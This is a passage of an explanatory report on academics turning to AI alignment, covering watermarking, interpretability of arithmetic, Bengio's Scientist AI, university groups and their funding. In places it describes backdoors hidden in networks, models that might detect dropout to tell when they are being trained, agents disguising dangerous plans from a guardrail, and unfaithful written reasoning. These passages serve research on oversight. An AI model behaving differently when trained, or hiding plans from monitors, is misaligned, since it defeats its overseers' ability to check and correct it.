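Over many choices, however, each token comes up as often as it should. The first token is chosen when its r is larger than the other token's r raised to the power 0.7/0.3. If each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the latter averages 0.3, so the first token is chosen 70 percent of the time. The watermark therefore doesn't reduce the text's quality, and a reader without the key sees ordinary text.

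Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document. In human-written text, the values should average about 0.5. The rule favors tokens with a high r, so watermarked text has a higher average, about 0.64 if every choice had the probabilities in this example. Over 100 such choices, chance alone would typically move the average by only about 0.03. The watermark leaves no trace when the model is certain of the next token, so it is weaker in short or predictable passages. Rewording the text also damages the watermark, because r depends on the exact words.

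In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls watermarking probably his best-known work in AI safety, but OpenAI never used it. Replying to a comment on his later post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he said this was partly because the company feared losing customers. A student who wants help cheating has a reason to prefer a chatbot without a watermark, so a company that acts alone may lose business without reducing cheating much. According to Aaronson, Google DeepMind did deploy something very similar, called SynthID, but people had to apply for access to the detector, which limited its use.

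The watermark deals with misuse by people, while Aaronson's other ideas were closer to the problem of keeping a powerful AI under control. In his 2022 announcement, he listed questions he might take up at OpenAI. One was how a system can learn safely when a wrong guess might be fatal. Standard learning theory counts how many examples a learner needs, and usually assumes its mistakes along the way are harmless. He also wanted to know what counts as an explanation of a network's output, and how hard it is to compute one.

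Another question was how a weak system could check the work of a stronger one. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak verifier can sometimes check claims from a vastly more powerful machine by asking it a series of well-chosen questions. AI safety researchers were even more eager than Aaronson to know whether such theorems could help people supervise an advanced AI. His answer was a cautious maybe, because the theorems apply to precisely stated mathematical problems, and nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for an AI to be aligned.

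His later agenda at the University of Texas kept interpretability and added two topics he had considered at OpenAI, cryptographic backdoors and generalization. A backdoor makes a network respond in a preset way to a secret input, and cryptography can make the backdoor extremely hard to find. An attacker could use one to sabotage a model, but a developer might use one as an off switch that the model couldn't detect and remove. Safety depends heavily on generalization to unfamiliar conditions. Classical theory explains why a system that does well on enough examples will do well on more examples of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in a situation unlike any of them.

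Aaronson admits that experiments have driven most recent progress in AI and will probably matter more than theory in alignment too. His argument for looking for proofs anyway came from Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI. "We tried it and it worked" is good enough for most products but may not be for safety, because a method that has passed every test could still fail when applied to a much more capable system. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them. After several years, Aaronson wrote that he still had no systematic account of what theorists could contribute, only a collection of separate problems on which theory had helped or plausibly might.

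### Looking for formulas inside a network

Tegmark's work changed more gradually. His papers listed in ML Anthology include a 2020 system for finding formulas in data and a 2022 image-generation method that borrowed from physics. That year he and his colleagues also published a theory of how small networks suddenly learn to generalize. By 2025 most of his listed papers were about how AI models work inside.

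The addition study mentioned earlier is an example of what he kept. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three medium-sized models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98 percent. The researchers wanted to know what procedure the models had learned, and focused on GPT-J because its structure is simpler.

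Kantamneni and Tegmark fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded its internal state for each. Then they applied a Fourier transform, a tool physicists often use to find repeating patterns. The states had strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the states also had a component that rose steadily with the number. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like a spring. They described each number by its position along a line and its positions on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

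The circles work like the dials of a clock. To add 37 and 25, the dial with period 10 starts at 7 and turns 5 steps, past 10 to 2, the last digit of 62. The dial with period 100 gives the last two digits, and the position along the line helps tell 62 from 162. The line alone could represent the whole answer, but the model stores it imprecisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the dials make addition more accurate, much as writing out digits is more accurate than using a slide rule.

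A network may contain a pattern without using it in its calculations, so they also tested whether the helix affected the model's answers. They ran the model on one sum and saved its internal state for the first number. Then they changed that number, ran the model again with the saved state put back, and measured how far this pushed the model toward the original answer. At the most effective layer, putting back the complete state raised the original answer's score by 8.34. Putting back only the helix, which takes nine numbers to describe, raised it by 7.21, while a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds.

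They also traced roughly where the calculation happened in GPT-J's 28 layers. The model copied the two numbers to the end of the sum mostly in layers 9 to 14, built a helix for the total in layers 14 to 18, and turned that helix into an answer in layers 19 to 27. About 1 percent of the neurons in the relevant part of the network were enough to get 80 percent of the sums right.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find exactly how the model combines two helices into a third. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, such as the one for the cosine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The title of their paper therefore goes slightly further than the evidence. The helix for the total also explained less of what happened in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. When they tried five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical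 summary on three.

Nikankin and colleagues had earlier proposed that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. Both accounts could be partly right, since Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

This work resembles Tegmark's research from 2020, except that in 2025 he was looking for a simple formula inside a network rather than in data. The approach suits addition unusually well, because researchers know the right answer to every sum and have good ideas about what the mathematics might look like. They have no comparable formula for deception. Arithmetic is still a sensible place to start, because a method that can't explain how a model adds is unlikely to explain how it deceives.

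### An AI that explains but does not act

On his research page, Bengio describes earlier work on topics including how neural networks learn useful representations of the world and generate new data. In his new project, the Scientist AI, he is trying to keep the understanding that models gain by imitating human text while avoiding the unintended goals he thinks they also gain from it.

A summary by LawZero, his nonprofit, divides agency into three parts that can each vary in degree: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

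The system has two main components. A generator proposes ideas, such as possible explanations for some evidence, and an estimator evaluates them neutrally. The separation is meant to allow creative thinking without treating the generator's suggestions as established truth.

LawZero also wants to change the training data. A network trained to imitate a forum post claiming that a vaccine is dangerous may repeat the claim. LawZero's method, called contextualization, would rewrite the data to distinguish facts from people's claims about them. The network would learn as fact only that someone made the claim, and would have to work out from other evidence how likely it is to be correct. This could also make the network less likely to flatter users, because what a user wants to hear is not evidence of what is true.

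The other main part of LawZero's plan is a training process in which the consequences of the system's forecasts never feed back into the system. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. Forecasts can affect the events they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for what happened after its forecasts could learn to make forecasts that brought about convenient events. It would then be pursuing a goal, even though its only official job was to predict.

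LawZero expects the finished system to help with scientific research and to act as a guardrail for other AIs. For example, before an AI agent carried out a plan, the Scientist AI could estimate how likely the plan was to cause serious harm, and a separate program could block it if the risk was too high.

How much of this works is still unclear. In an interview for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said he was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. Goldman reported that a line of thinking, rather than any single breakthrough, had changed Bengio's mind. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, and said such resources would be essential for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components at scale. LawZero had not yet shown that a full-scale version would be both capable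 and free of goals.

In one LawZero experiment on existing models, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Given some examples, they could also distinguish between two kinds of disturbance, one of which, dropout, is a technique developers sometimes use during training. A model that can detect dropout might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently then. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, but it makes the worry more concrete. It is stronger evidence for Bengio's claim that a new design is needed than for the particular design he proposes.

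The main objection to the Scientist AI is that someone could easily turn it into an agent. A person or a simple program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and report the result. The Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own, but the combined system would pursue the user's goals with all of the Scientist AI's intelligence. Companies would have strong reasons to do this. According to Goldman, Bengio said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2025 that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible". He also worries that his own technology could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. He has given LawZero a prominent board partly for this reason, but the board can't control what other developers do with the idea.

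The guardrail is a partial answer, since it lets companies keep their agents and adds a check on them. But the check would have to interpret an agent's plans well enough to detect dangerous ones, including any that a very capable agent had tried to disguise. It would also have to be fast and cheap enough that companies would use it.

The training method also might not prevent goals from forming. Removing rewards for consequences closes off one way a network could acquire them, but there may be others, and interpretability researchers can't yet inspect a large network well enough to rule them out. Bengio acknowledged to Goldman that his optimism was uncommon among people who work on catastrophic risks from AI. The design is a serious attempt to address a real cause of the problem, but his confidence currently rests more on argument than on tests of a working system.

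### A change of question or a change of method

When a lab changes its question but keeps its methods, its students' training and much of its software remain useful. Grosse's advertisement for MATS applicants lists strong applied mathematics, especially numerical linear algebra, the same background someone would have needed to work on K-FAC in 2015. When someone asked Aaronson, then 41, in 2022 whether he was too old to contribute to AI, he answered that he would be doing complexity theory "continuous with what I've done for the rest of my career". Tegmark was still fitting simple equations to complicated data.

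Bengio still works on getting neural networks to represent the world and reason about it, but he is trying to change what they learn from and what they are for. Duvenaud was known for combining neural networks with differential equations and later worked on evaluations of dangerous behavior, so he probably had to change his methods more than Grosse did.

Professors can move into alignment more easily if they keep their old methods, but this also affects which problems get attention. Aaronson wanted a question on which he had an unusual angle, which is sensible for one scientist because it makes success more likely. If everyone chooses this way, however, plenty of people will work on problems that resemble optimization or complexity theory, and few will work on problems unlike anything professors already do.

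Even with a familiar method, a professor could depend on a company to study the new questions. Grosse could invent K-FAC at a university, but he needed Anthropic's models and training data to apply it to a 52-billion-parameter model. Aaronson could design a watermark with pen and paper, but only OpenAI could put it into ChatGPT. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this dependence by studying models that anyone can download, and Sindlinger and colleagues did so by training their own. In both cases, the models were much smaller than the ones people worry about most.

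## What are the new university groups and centers?

A professor can switch an existing lab to alignment research without founding a new group, because the lab already has students, grants and computers. Bowman and Aaronson nevertheless recruited groups to work on it. Other professors have set up cross-department initiatives, and universities and one state government have created centers. The table lists five American examples, roughly from least to most formal.

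| Group | Began | People | Standing | Who started it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's theory group, University of Texas at Austin | 2025 | Aaronson, two doctoral students and several undergraduates at the start | Part of his lab in computer science | A professor who had turned to alignment |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | 2022 | About a dozen researchers at the start | A name for people in existing departments | A professor who had turned to alignment |
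| AI+Human Objectives Initiative, University of Texas at Austin | By November 2025 | 13 faculty members | A two-year initiative across departments | Professors with an outside grant |
| Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence, UC San Diego | October 2026 | Six professors lead its two projects | A center shared by two schools | The university |
| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton University | Announced January 2026, launched November 2026 | More than 80 researchers | A state center at a public university | The governor and a donor |

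### The NYU Alignment Research Group

When Bowman first advertised for alignment researchers at NYU, before his leave, he planned a research center inspired by Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In 2022, he announced only a group. In his post for NYU, he wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He meant the name to signal that he and the dozen or so researchers who joined at the start would choose research that tried to address the risks he had described.

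The NYU Alignment Research Group still describes itself as a set of researchers, and its website sends visitors to the members' own pages for their publications and funding. In the group's early 2023 job notice, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, Bowman told candidates that they would also belong to three established units: the Center for Data Science, which grants doctorates, a machine-learning lab with 18 professors, and a language-processing group with five. The units offered desks, visiting speakers and sometimes more than 30 high-end graphics processors. Candidates had to mention Bowman's name prominently because other research groups used the same application form.

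Bowman didn't need a building or administrative staff to start the group, and he probably didn't have to wait for a committee's approval. But without that institutional support, the group had little to keep it going if he left.

Its main subject was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor can't fully check. In his founding post, Bowman listed three proposed methods, all of which use AI systems to help with the supervision:

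- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.
- **Amplification:** A person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model become the next assistants.
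- **Recursive reward modeling:** People use AI assistants to help them grade another system's work, and developers train the system on those grades. The improved system can then help people grade harder work.

Bowman considered these some of the best-vetted ideas in alignment. He thought they could be a large part of a solution if they worked, but researchers had done little to find out whether they did.

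Testing them is awkward because the supervisor has to know less than the AI system, or there is nothing to test, but the experimenter has to know the right answer to score the result. The group planned to use sandwiching, in which the system knows more than the participants but less than the experts who check their answers. For example, people with no medical training might try to answer medical questions with the help of a chatbot that knows a lot of medicine but sometimes gets it wrong. Doctors then mark the answers. If the participants can reliably get correct answers from the chatbot, their method might also help people supervise a system that no expert can check.

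Two papers from November 2023, listed in dblp's *David Rein*, fit this plan closely. One introduced GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions meant to be "Google-proof", so that someone outside the field can't just look up the answers. Sandwiching experiments need questions of this sort. The other, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate and found that it helped. Five people worked on both papers, including Bowman, Rein and Julian Michael, who had led the 2022 survey of language researchers. In NYU Center for Data Science's *Julian Michael*, Michael says he is especially interested in debate as a way to train and evaluate models.

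Bowman's group also planned to study whether training a model to be truthful about simple questions makes it truthful about difficult ones. Another project concerned models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning may not be what determines the answer, so the group wanted to measure how much it could differ from the model's actual reasoning and whether further training could prevent this. Several members had already helped with the inverse scaling prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

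The new projects drew on Bowman's experience with benchmarks. He also announced on his older university homepage two new reading tests, QuALITY and SQuALITY, which use material written by specialists.

### How the group continued without Bowman

Bowman has been on leave for almost all of the group's existence. He warned early applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor than usual in the first year because he would also be at Anthropic, so he wanted people who could work fairly independently. The job advertised in 2023 also involved working independently. The new researcher would lead or oversee projects, develop a research agenda and direct more junior staff and students, on a one-year contract that NYU could renew.

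At first he seems to have expected to come back. In early 2023, he told Potts that he would spend more time with people working on AI governance as his sabbatical ended. He also described the group as a way to bring together people who rarely talked to one another, including alignment researchers at AI companies and small nonprofits, mainstream language researchers, and researchers on the ethics of present-day AI. He wanted to hire some people who were still computer scientists to some extent but knew more than he did about ethics and policy. He was also recruiting outside NYU. According to Princeton University's *AI Safety*, he gave a talk there that February on why AI safety matters and how to get involved, and Rein followed with one on scalable oversight.

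But Bowman's leave continued, and on his older homepage he wrote that he expected it to last through at least 2025. He was still advising research at NYU but had stopped taking new students. This is a serious change for a university lab, because existing students graduate and nobody replaces them unless another professor admits new ones.

He He and Mengye Ren, both assistant professors of computer science and data science, now provide that continuity. In July 2026, NYU announced that the group had joined Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities on six continents that is meant to expand independent safety research. A red team tries to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. Membership came with a small gift. The announcement names Bowman, He and Ren as the group's leaders.

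On his current homepage, however, Bowman says that he led the group "during 2022-24", and his biography in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* includes the phrase "when I was active at NYU". Bowman is the better authority on his own job, so Ren and He have probably run the group without him since 2024. NYU may have kept his name because he is still officially an associate professor there.

He He did not have to change direction as sharply as Bowman did. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, He He describes research on how language systems fail in unfamiliar situations, on text generators that don't state falsehoods, and on AI systems that learn from people through conversation. These subjects fit easily under alignment. A group's research can change a good deal while its name stays the same. NYU's 2026 announcement describes the group's research in almost the same words as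 the group's website, so it is good evidence that the group still exists but weak evidence of what its members now study.

### Aaronson's theory group

Aaronson's group at the University of Texas is smaller and even less formal. When he announced it in 2025, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on theoretical computer science for alignment. A large grant would let him add students and postdocs over the next few years. Prospective doctoral students were to apply to the regular computer science program and name him as a possible advisor.

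Aaronson also wanted his group to act as a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. People who work on alignment every day can better tell which problems matter for safety, while his students can better tell which are precise enough to prove theorems about.

Aaronson and several students were already working closely with the Alignment Research Center, the Berkeley nonprofit that his former student Paul Christiano founded. Its researchers look for algorithms that can explain a neural network's behavior, and it invites graduate students and postdocs for visits of about ten weeks. Students in Austin can therefore get specialist advice that a professor new to the field might not be able to give. Aaronson was also applying for grants in quantum complexity theory, so the new group has not replaced his old research.

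### Groups that cross departments

Aaronson is also one of 13 faculty members in the university's AI+Human Objectives Initiative, or AHOI, but he doesn't lead it. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists four philosophers, one of whom is also a geographer, and only three computer scientists. The rest work in linguistics, economics, journalism, information studies and business. The initiative covers the alignment, safety and social effects of AI, with an emphasis on how AI agents make decisions. Philosophers have long studied rational decisions, which helps explain why so many are members.

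Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, recorded a two-year gift to UT Austin for AI safety research and field-building led by the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox. The gift's length and the named leaders suggest that it was for AHOI. By November 2025, according to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*, AHOI's co-leaders were Knox, the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman. If the gift was for AHOI, the initiative has already replaced one of its first leaders, Tarsney, who is still on its membership list.

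UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge* describes AHOI as a two-year effort to connect academic research with the part of the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism. Knox thought both would benefit from more contact, so AHOI mainly brings people from different departments together through talks and a mailing list, while each professor keeps a separate lab. None of these accounts suggests that it began because one professor had changed their views.

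Members of Carnegie Mellon's center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) try to identify safety problems that today's systems don't yet show, according to its home page, *Conceptual Research on Safe AI*. The page doesn't name a director or give a founding date. It thanks Coefficient Giving, a name the funder adopted in November 2025, so at least that part of the page is no older than that. The center may have been started by a professor who turned to alignment research, but the page gives no evidence either way.

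An organization called a "center" may or may not have its own staff or budget. Bo Li directs the Center of Safe and Responsible AI at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. CARE's *Center of Safe and Responsible AI* divides the center's work into seven areas. One aim is to prove mathematical upper limits on the risk from an AI system. Seven areas would be a lot for a single lab, but they could also be headings for work that affiliated professors were doing anyway.

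### Centers created from above

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research began with a decision by politicians and a donor. Governor Kathy Hochul first announced it in January 2026 together with Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg who had studied at Binghamton University. Anne D'Alleva, Binghamton's president, said in SUNY's announcement that it would bring together research, ethical leadership and public engagement. (SUNY is the State University of New York, the public system to which Binghamton belongs.)

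Binghamton University planned a fairly conventional center, the *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. One of its main purposes is to hire professors, postdocs and graduate students to work on AI safety and security. Such hiring adds people to the field without waiting for established professors to change direction. The center would also serve as a research hub for the whole SUNY system and build on Empire AI, a computing project that the state shares with private partners.

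By the launch on November 10, the plan had grown into a statewide network. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), the center would bring together more than 80 scientists at the governor's direction and would test the most advanced AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Its interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, a dean at Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia, who was the university's executive vice president for research when she was appointed (Keswani, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, 2026).

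The 80 researchers will stay at their own institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a local news report. The state also plans to recruit nationally in areas ranging from the mathematical limits of AI and formal software verification to interpretability, alignment, hardware security and biosecurity. Many of these are established fields, so a scientist could join without changing subject. The figure of 80 is therefore not directly comparable to Bowman's dozen, who had committed to choosing their research based on its bearing on the risks.

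Unlike a professor's group, the center has a connection to a regulator. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state office that registers these companies can ask the center for help. If that works, university researchers could get a result to the people who enforce the law without first having to persuade a company.

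CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) calls the New York center the first of its kind in the country. That is fair if it means a state-backed network for testing advanced models, but Russell's center in Berkeley was training doctoral students in AI safety nine years earlier. The New York center had barely begun work by December 2026. Its first summit, an invitation-only meeting in Binghamton, was due to start two days after the launch, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*.

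UC San Diego announced a more modest effort, the Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence, on October 28, 2026. The center is a partnership between the university's school of data science and computing and its school of arts and humanities, with three years of support. Fox reports in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* that it will start with two projects. Mikhail Belkin, a data scientist, and Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher who also has a post in data science, lead the project on alignment and society. Their questions include which training practices create the greatest risks and how to evaluate a system that may outperform its evaluators, the problem Bowman's group took up in 2022.

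Four computing professors, Tauhidur Rahman, Lily Weng, Haojian Jin and Rose Yu, lead the other project. They will develop ways to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions toward a larger goal. They plan to make their testing software open source, which would let researchers elsewhere repeat the tests. Researchers often can't do this with a company's internal evaluations.

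The chancellor and two deans introduced the San Diego center, and its structure follows the university's divisions. Some of the six professors may well have already been moving toward alignment and asked for a center to support them. A university's announcement is weak evidence about whether this happened, because it naturally credits the institution.

### Britain, continental Europe and China

Similar groups outside the United States have varied origins. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen hired Maksym Andriushchenko to lead a new AI Safety and Alignment Group. According to the institute's *AI Safety and Alignment*, the group's members work on the alignment of AI agents, rigorous evaluations and how models generalize from their training data. Andriushchenko came from a postdoc in Switzerland and had already worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety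 institute.

Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab is a looser match. The philosopher Philipp Koralus leads it with support from the Cosmos Institute, and took up a new professorship in philosophy and AI. He was already known for research on human reasoning, so this could count as a change of direction by an established professor. But the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* says the lab aims to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software that helps people flourish. That work overlaps with alignment but doesn't require studying whether an AI system obeys its developers.

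At Peking University, the PKU-Alignment Group studies the algorithms and mechanisms behind alignment, including for robots that act on what they see and read. Its subject is closer to the NYU group's than the Oxford lab's is. Like the New York center, the University of Hong Kong's new Centre for AI and Cybersecurity Research was founded jointly by a university and an outside body, in this case the Global Cybersecurity Alliance. It focuses more on security than on alignment. In *Center for AI and Cybersecurity Research Launching*, gHale (2026) reported that Ho Chen, who holds the university's chair of cybersecurity, would be its acting director.

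### What a group needs when its founder is away

Only NYU's group is known to have gone through a long absence by its founder, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a group in that position most needs a second professor. Research scientists like Michael can run projects and mentor students daily, but they can't normally replace a student's advisor. Bowman's senior hires could keep the work going for a year or two, but once he stopped accepting students, the group needed its other professors, He and Ren, to take on new ones.

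Aaronson's group, as he announced it, has no second professor. If he left for a company again, his doctoral students might have trouble finding another advisor in Austin who could judge a thesis on complexity theory and alignment. He could set aside part of his time for them, as he did while at OpenAI. That is probably easier for a theorist, who can discuss a proof by video call, than for someone who has to run experiments on a company's private models.

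AHOI has 13 members and several leaders but depends on short-term money. Its main contact, Knox, is a research associate professor, a post that universities usually fund through grants. When a two-year grant ends, a group like this needs a new one. Stanford's AI safety center is more stable. Stanford University's *Our People* lists three faculty co-directors from two departments, an executive director, and separate staff for communications and industry partnerships. If one of the professors took a sabbatical, a doctoral student would not have to run the center.

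A formal center's budget and title make it likely to outlast its director, but it may stop working on alignment, because affiliated professors aren't obliged to work on it and a new governor or dean may prefer a different subject. Members of a group that forms around a professor who turned to alignment care about the subject but may have no institution to rely on. Some researchers avoid both problems by working outside universities. Bengio did so with LawZero, and the cryptographers and other scientists behind RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* have also chosen an independent nonprofit. In New York, both directors are interim, so the question of succession will come up early.

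## Who paid for the change?

A professor who turns to alignment keeps a salary, but most of the lab's project grants have to stay with the old subject. New students therefore need years of new funding. At the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson works, most computer science doctoral students receive support for their first five years, according to UT Austin's *Cost & Aid*. Some of that support can come from teaching jobs of 20 hours a week, but individual professors decide on research assistantships, one semester at a time. An advisor with no alignment grant can let a student work on alignment but can't pay for much of that time.

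### Private grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears most often in these cases. It recommended the grant that Aaronson announced in 2025. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years, for research on several topics that involve both AI safety and computational complexity theory.

Good Ventures also lists the two-year gift to UT Austin for work led by Tarsney and Knox at $885,000. Wolman (2025) reports in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research* that Knox co-leads AHOI as part of a Coefficient Giving grant for research on the beliefs, values and decisions of artificial agents. The gift and the grant are very probably the same money.

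Other awards were smaller. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a team at Waterloo and Carleton that wants to make AI systems safer. At Stanford, Open Philanthropy recommended $153,820 for alignment research by Professor Clark Barrett and a student, Scott Viteri. Open Philanthropy had already supported Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT when it recommended another $30,000 over three years, or $10,000 a year, which is too little to pay a doctoral student.

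Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made Grosse a senior fellow in 2024. According to its profile of him, he is using the fellowship to study how to find out which of a model's properties a stage of training has changed, and how to find very rare behaviors, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or put a limit on their probability. The profile does not give the fellowship's amount. Schmidt Sciences also runs open competitions. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists one from 2026 that offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behavior in language models. Three Ohio State researchers had already won $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety.

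OpenAI advertised for newcomers to alignment through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt. The program offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million each. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

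The smallest gift went to one of the oldest groups. Microsoft gave the NYU Alignment Research Group $25,000, which NYU describes as unrestricted.

### Government programs

The US program closest to alignment, the NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), opened for proposals in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four, so even the largest award would have been slightly smaller than Aaronson's grant.

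The NSF call covered some alignment research topics, including systems that competently pursue goals nobody intended and methods for interpreting what a model has learned. But applicants had to define safety precisely and show how they would establish it for a whole system. NSF excluded research on defending against attackers, as well as projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance.

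NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Most were about robots, self-driving vehicles, power grids or general methods for safe control. Only two were clearly about generative AI: a Harvard project on theoretical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and a UCLA and Illinois project on checking their output. A professor who wanted to study deception in language models could have applied, but the program suited control engineers better.

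It was also partly private. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for it, equal to a quarter of the planned total.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By early 2026 the project had £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and had chosen its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. It offers up to £1 million per project, though the average works out at about £450,000. Bengio's LawZero received a grant for the Scientist AI. Other recipients came from well outside machine learning, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behavior.

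The Canadian research organization CIFAR joined the British effort by funding four projects. Each would receive $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, with a possible second year and access to computing (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One grant went to Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, who helped write the 2024 list of language questions that large models had not solved. Jin will use game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Another went to Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, who will use simulated data from high-energy physics to test theories of how AI learns.

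The largest of these commitments is the $55 million for the New York center at Binghamton. Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) splits it into $30 million from Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) attributes the private part to a group of donors led by Secunda. The state's share is a capital investment, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, so the gift will probably have to cover most of the salaries.

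### Free computing

Some labs need computers as much as money for salaries. The Center for AI Safety gives researchers free use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s, powerful chips for training and running AI models. Researchers have used it to study the one-way recall of facts that Grosse's team also found, and to detect malicious Android apps, a topic further from alignment.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* that the cluster was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. Of the 16 professors whose job titles it lists, nine are assistant professors. They were probably building their first labs, so the cluster may have helped young professors start in safety more than it helped older ones switch. The center now accepts new outside applicants only if they already have a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety.

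Britain's program also includes computing. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that Amazon's contribution was £5 million in cloud credits.

### How many people $1.65 million supports

Aaronson's grant comes to $550,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows a university to add up to 10 percent of a project's direct costs for overhead (general expenses such as buildings and administration). If UT Austin takes the full 10 percent, $50,000 a year goes to the university and $500,000 is left for research.

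UT Austin's *COERA Budgeting Practices* lists assistantship pay rates for 2025–26. They come from the College of Education, so applying them to computer science is an assumption. A student on a standard 20-hour assistantship earns half the full-time rate of $56,467.

| Cost per year | Doctoral student | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $28,233 | $65,000 |
| Benefits | $4,094 | $20,930 |
| Tuition | $11,045 | None |
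| Total | $43,372 | $85,930 |

Two postdocs would cost $171,860. The remaining $328,140 would pay for seven students and leave about $24,500 for travel, computers and everything else. Without postdocs, the grant could support 11 students.

Seven students is close to the limit, however. UT Austin tells its researchers to budget for pay rises of 3 percent a year and smaller increases in tuition and benefits. With these increases, two postdocs and seven students would, over three years, use all but about $28,000 of the $1.5 million available for direct costs. With six students, the group would have about $54,000 a year for other expenses, possibly including summer pay for Aaronson.

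Computer science students may also cost more than the table's figure of about $2,350 a month. UT Austin's *Doctoral Fellowships* lists a nine-month stipend of $24,300, or $2,700 a month, for the department's strongest applicants. If every student earned that much all year, the first year's budget would cover six students instead of seven. But UT Austin's *Fringe Benefits* lists a slightly lower benefits rate for staff, which would save about $1,100 per postdoc. Two postdocs and six students is a reasonable estimate, and would be a large group for a theorist.

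The overhead rule leaves much more of the grant for research. UT Austin's standard overhead rate for research on campus is 59.5 percent. If that applied to all of Aaronson's direct costs, only about $345,000 of the $550,000 would be left for research, enough for two postdocs and not quite four students. The real gap would be a little smaller, because the university exempts some costs. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* sets the same 10 percent limit for universities. A dollar from either funder therefore pays for more students than a dollar from a typical federal grant, though the university still has to pay for its buildings and administrators.

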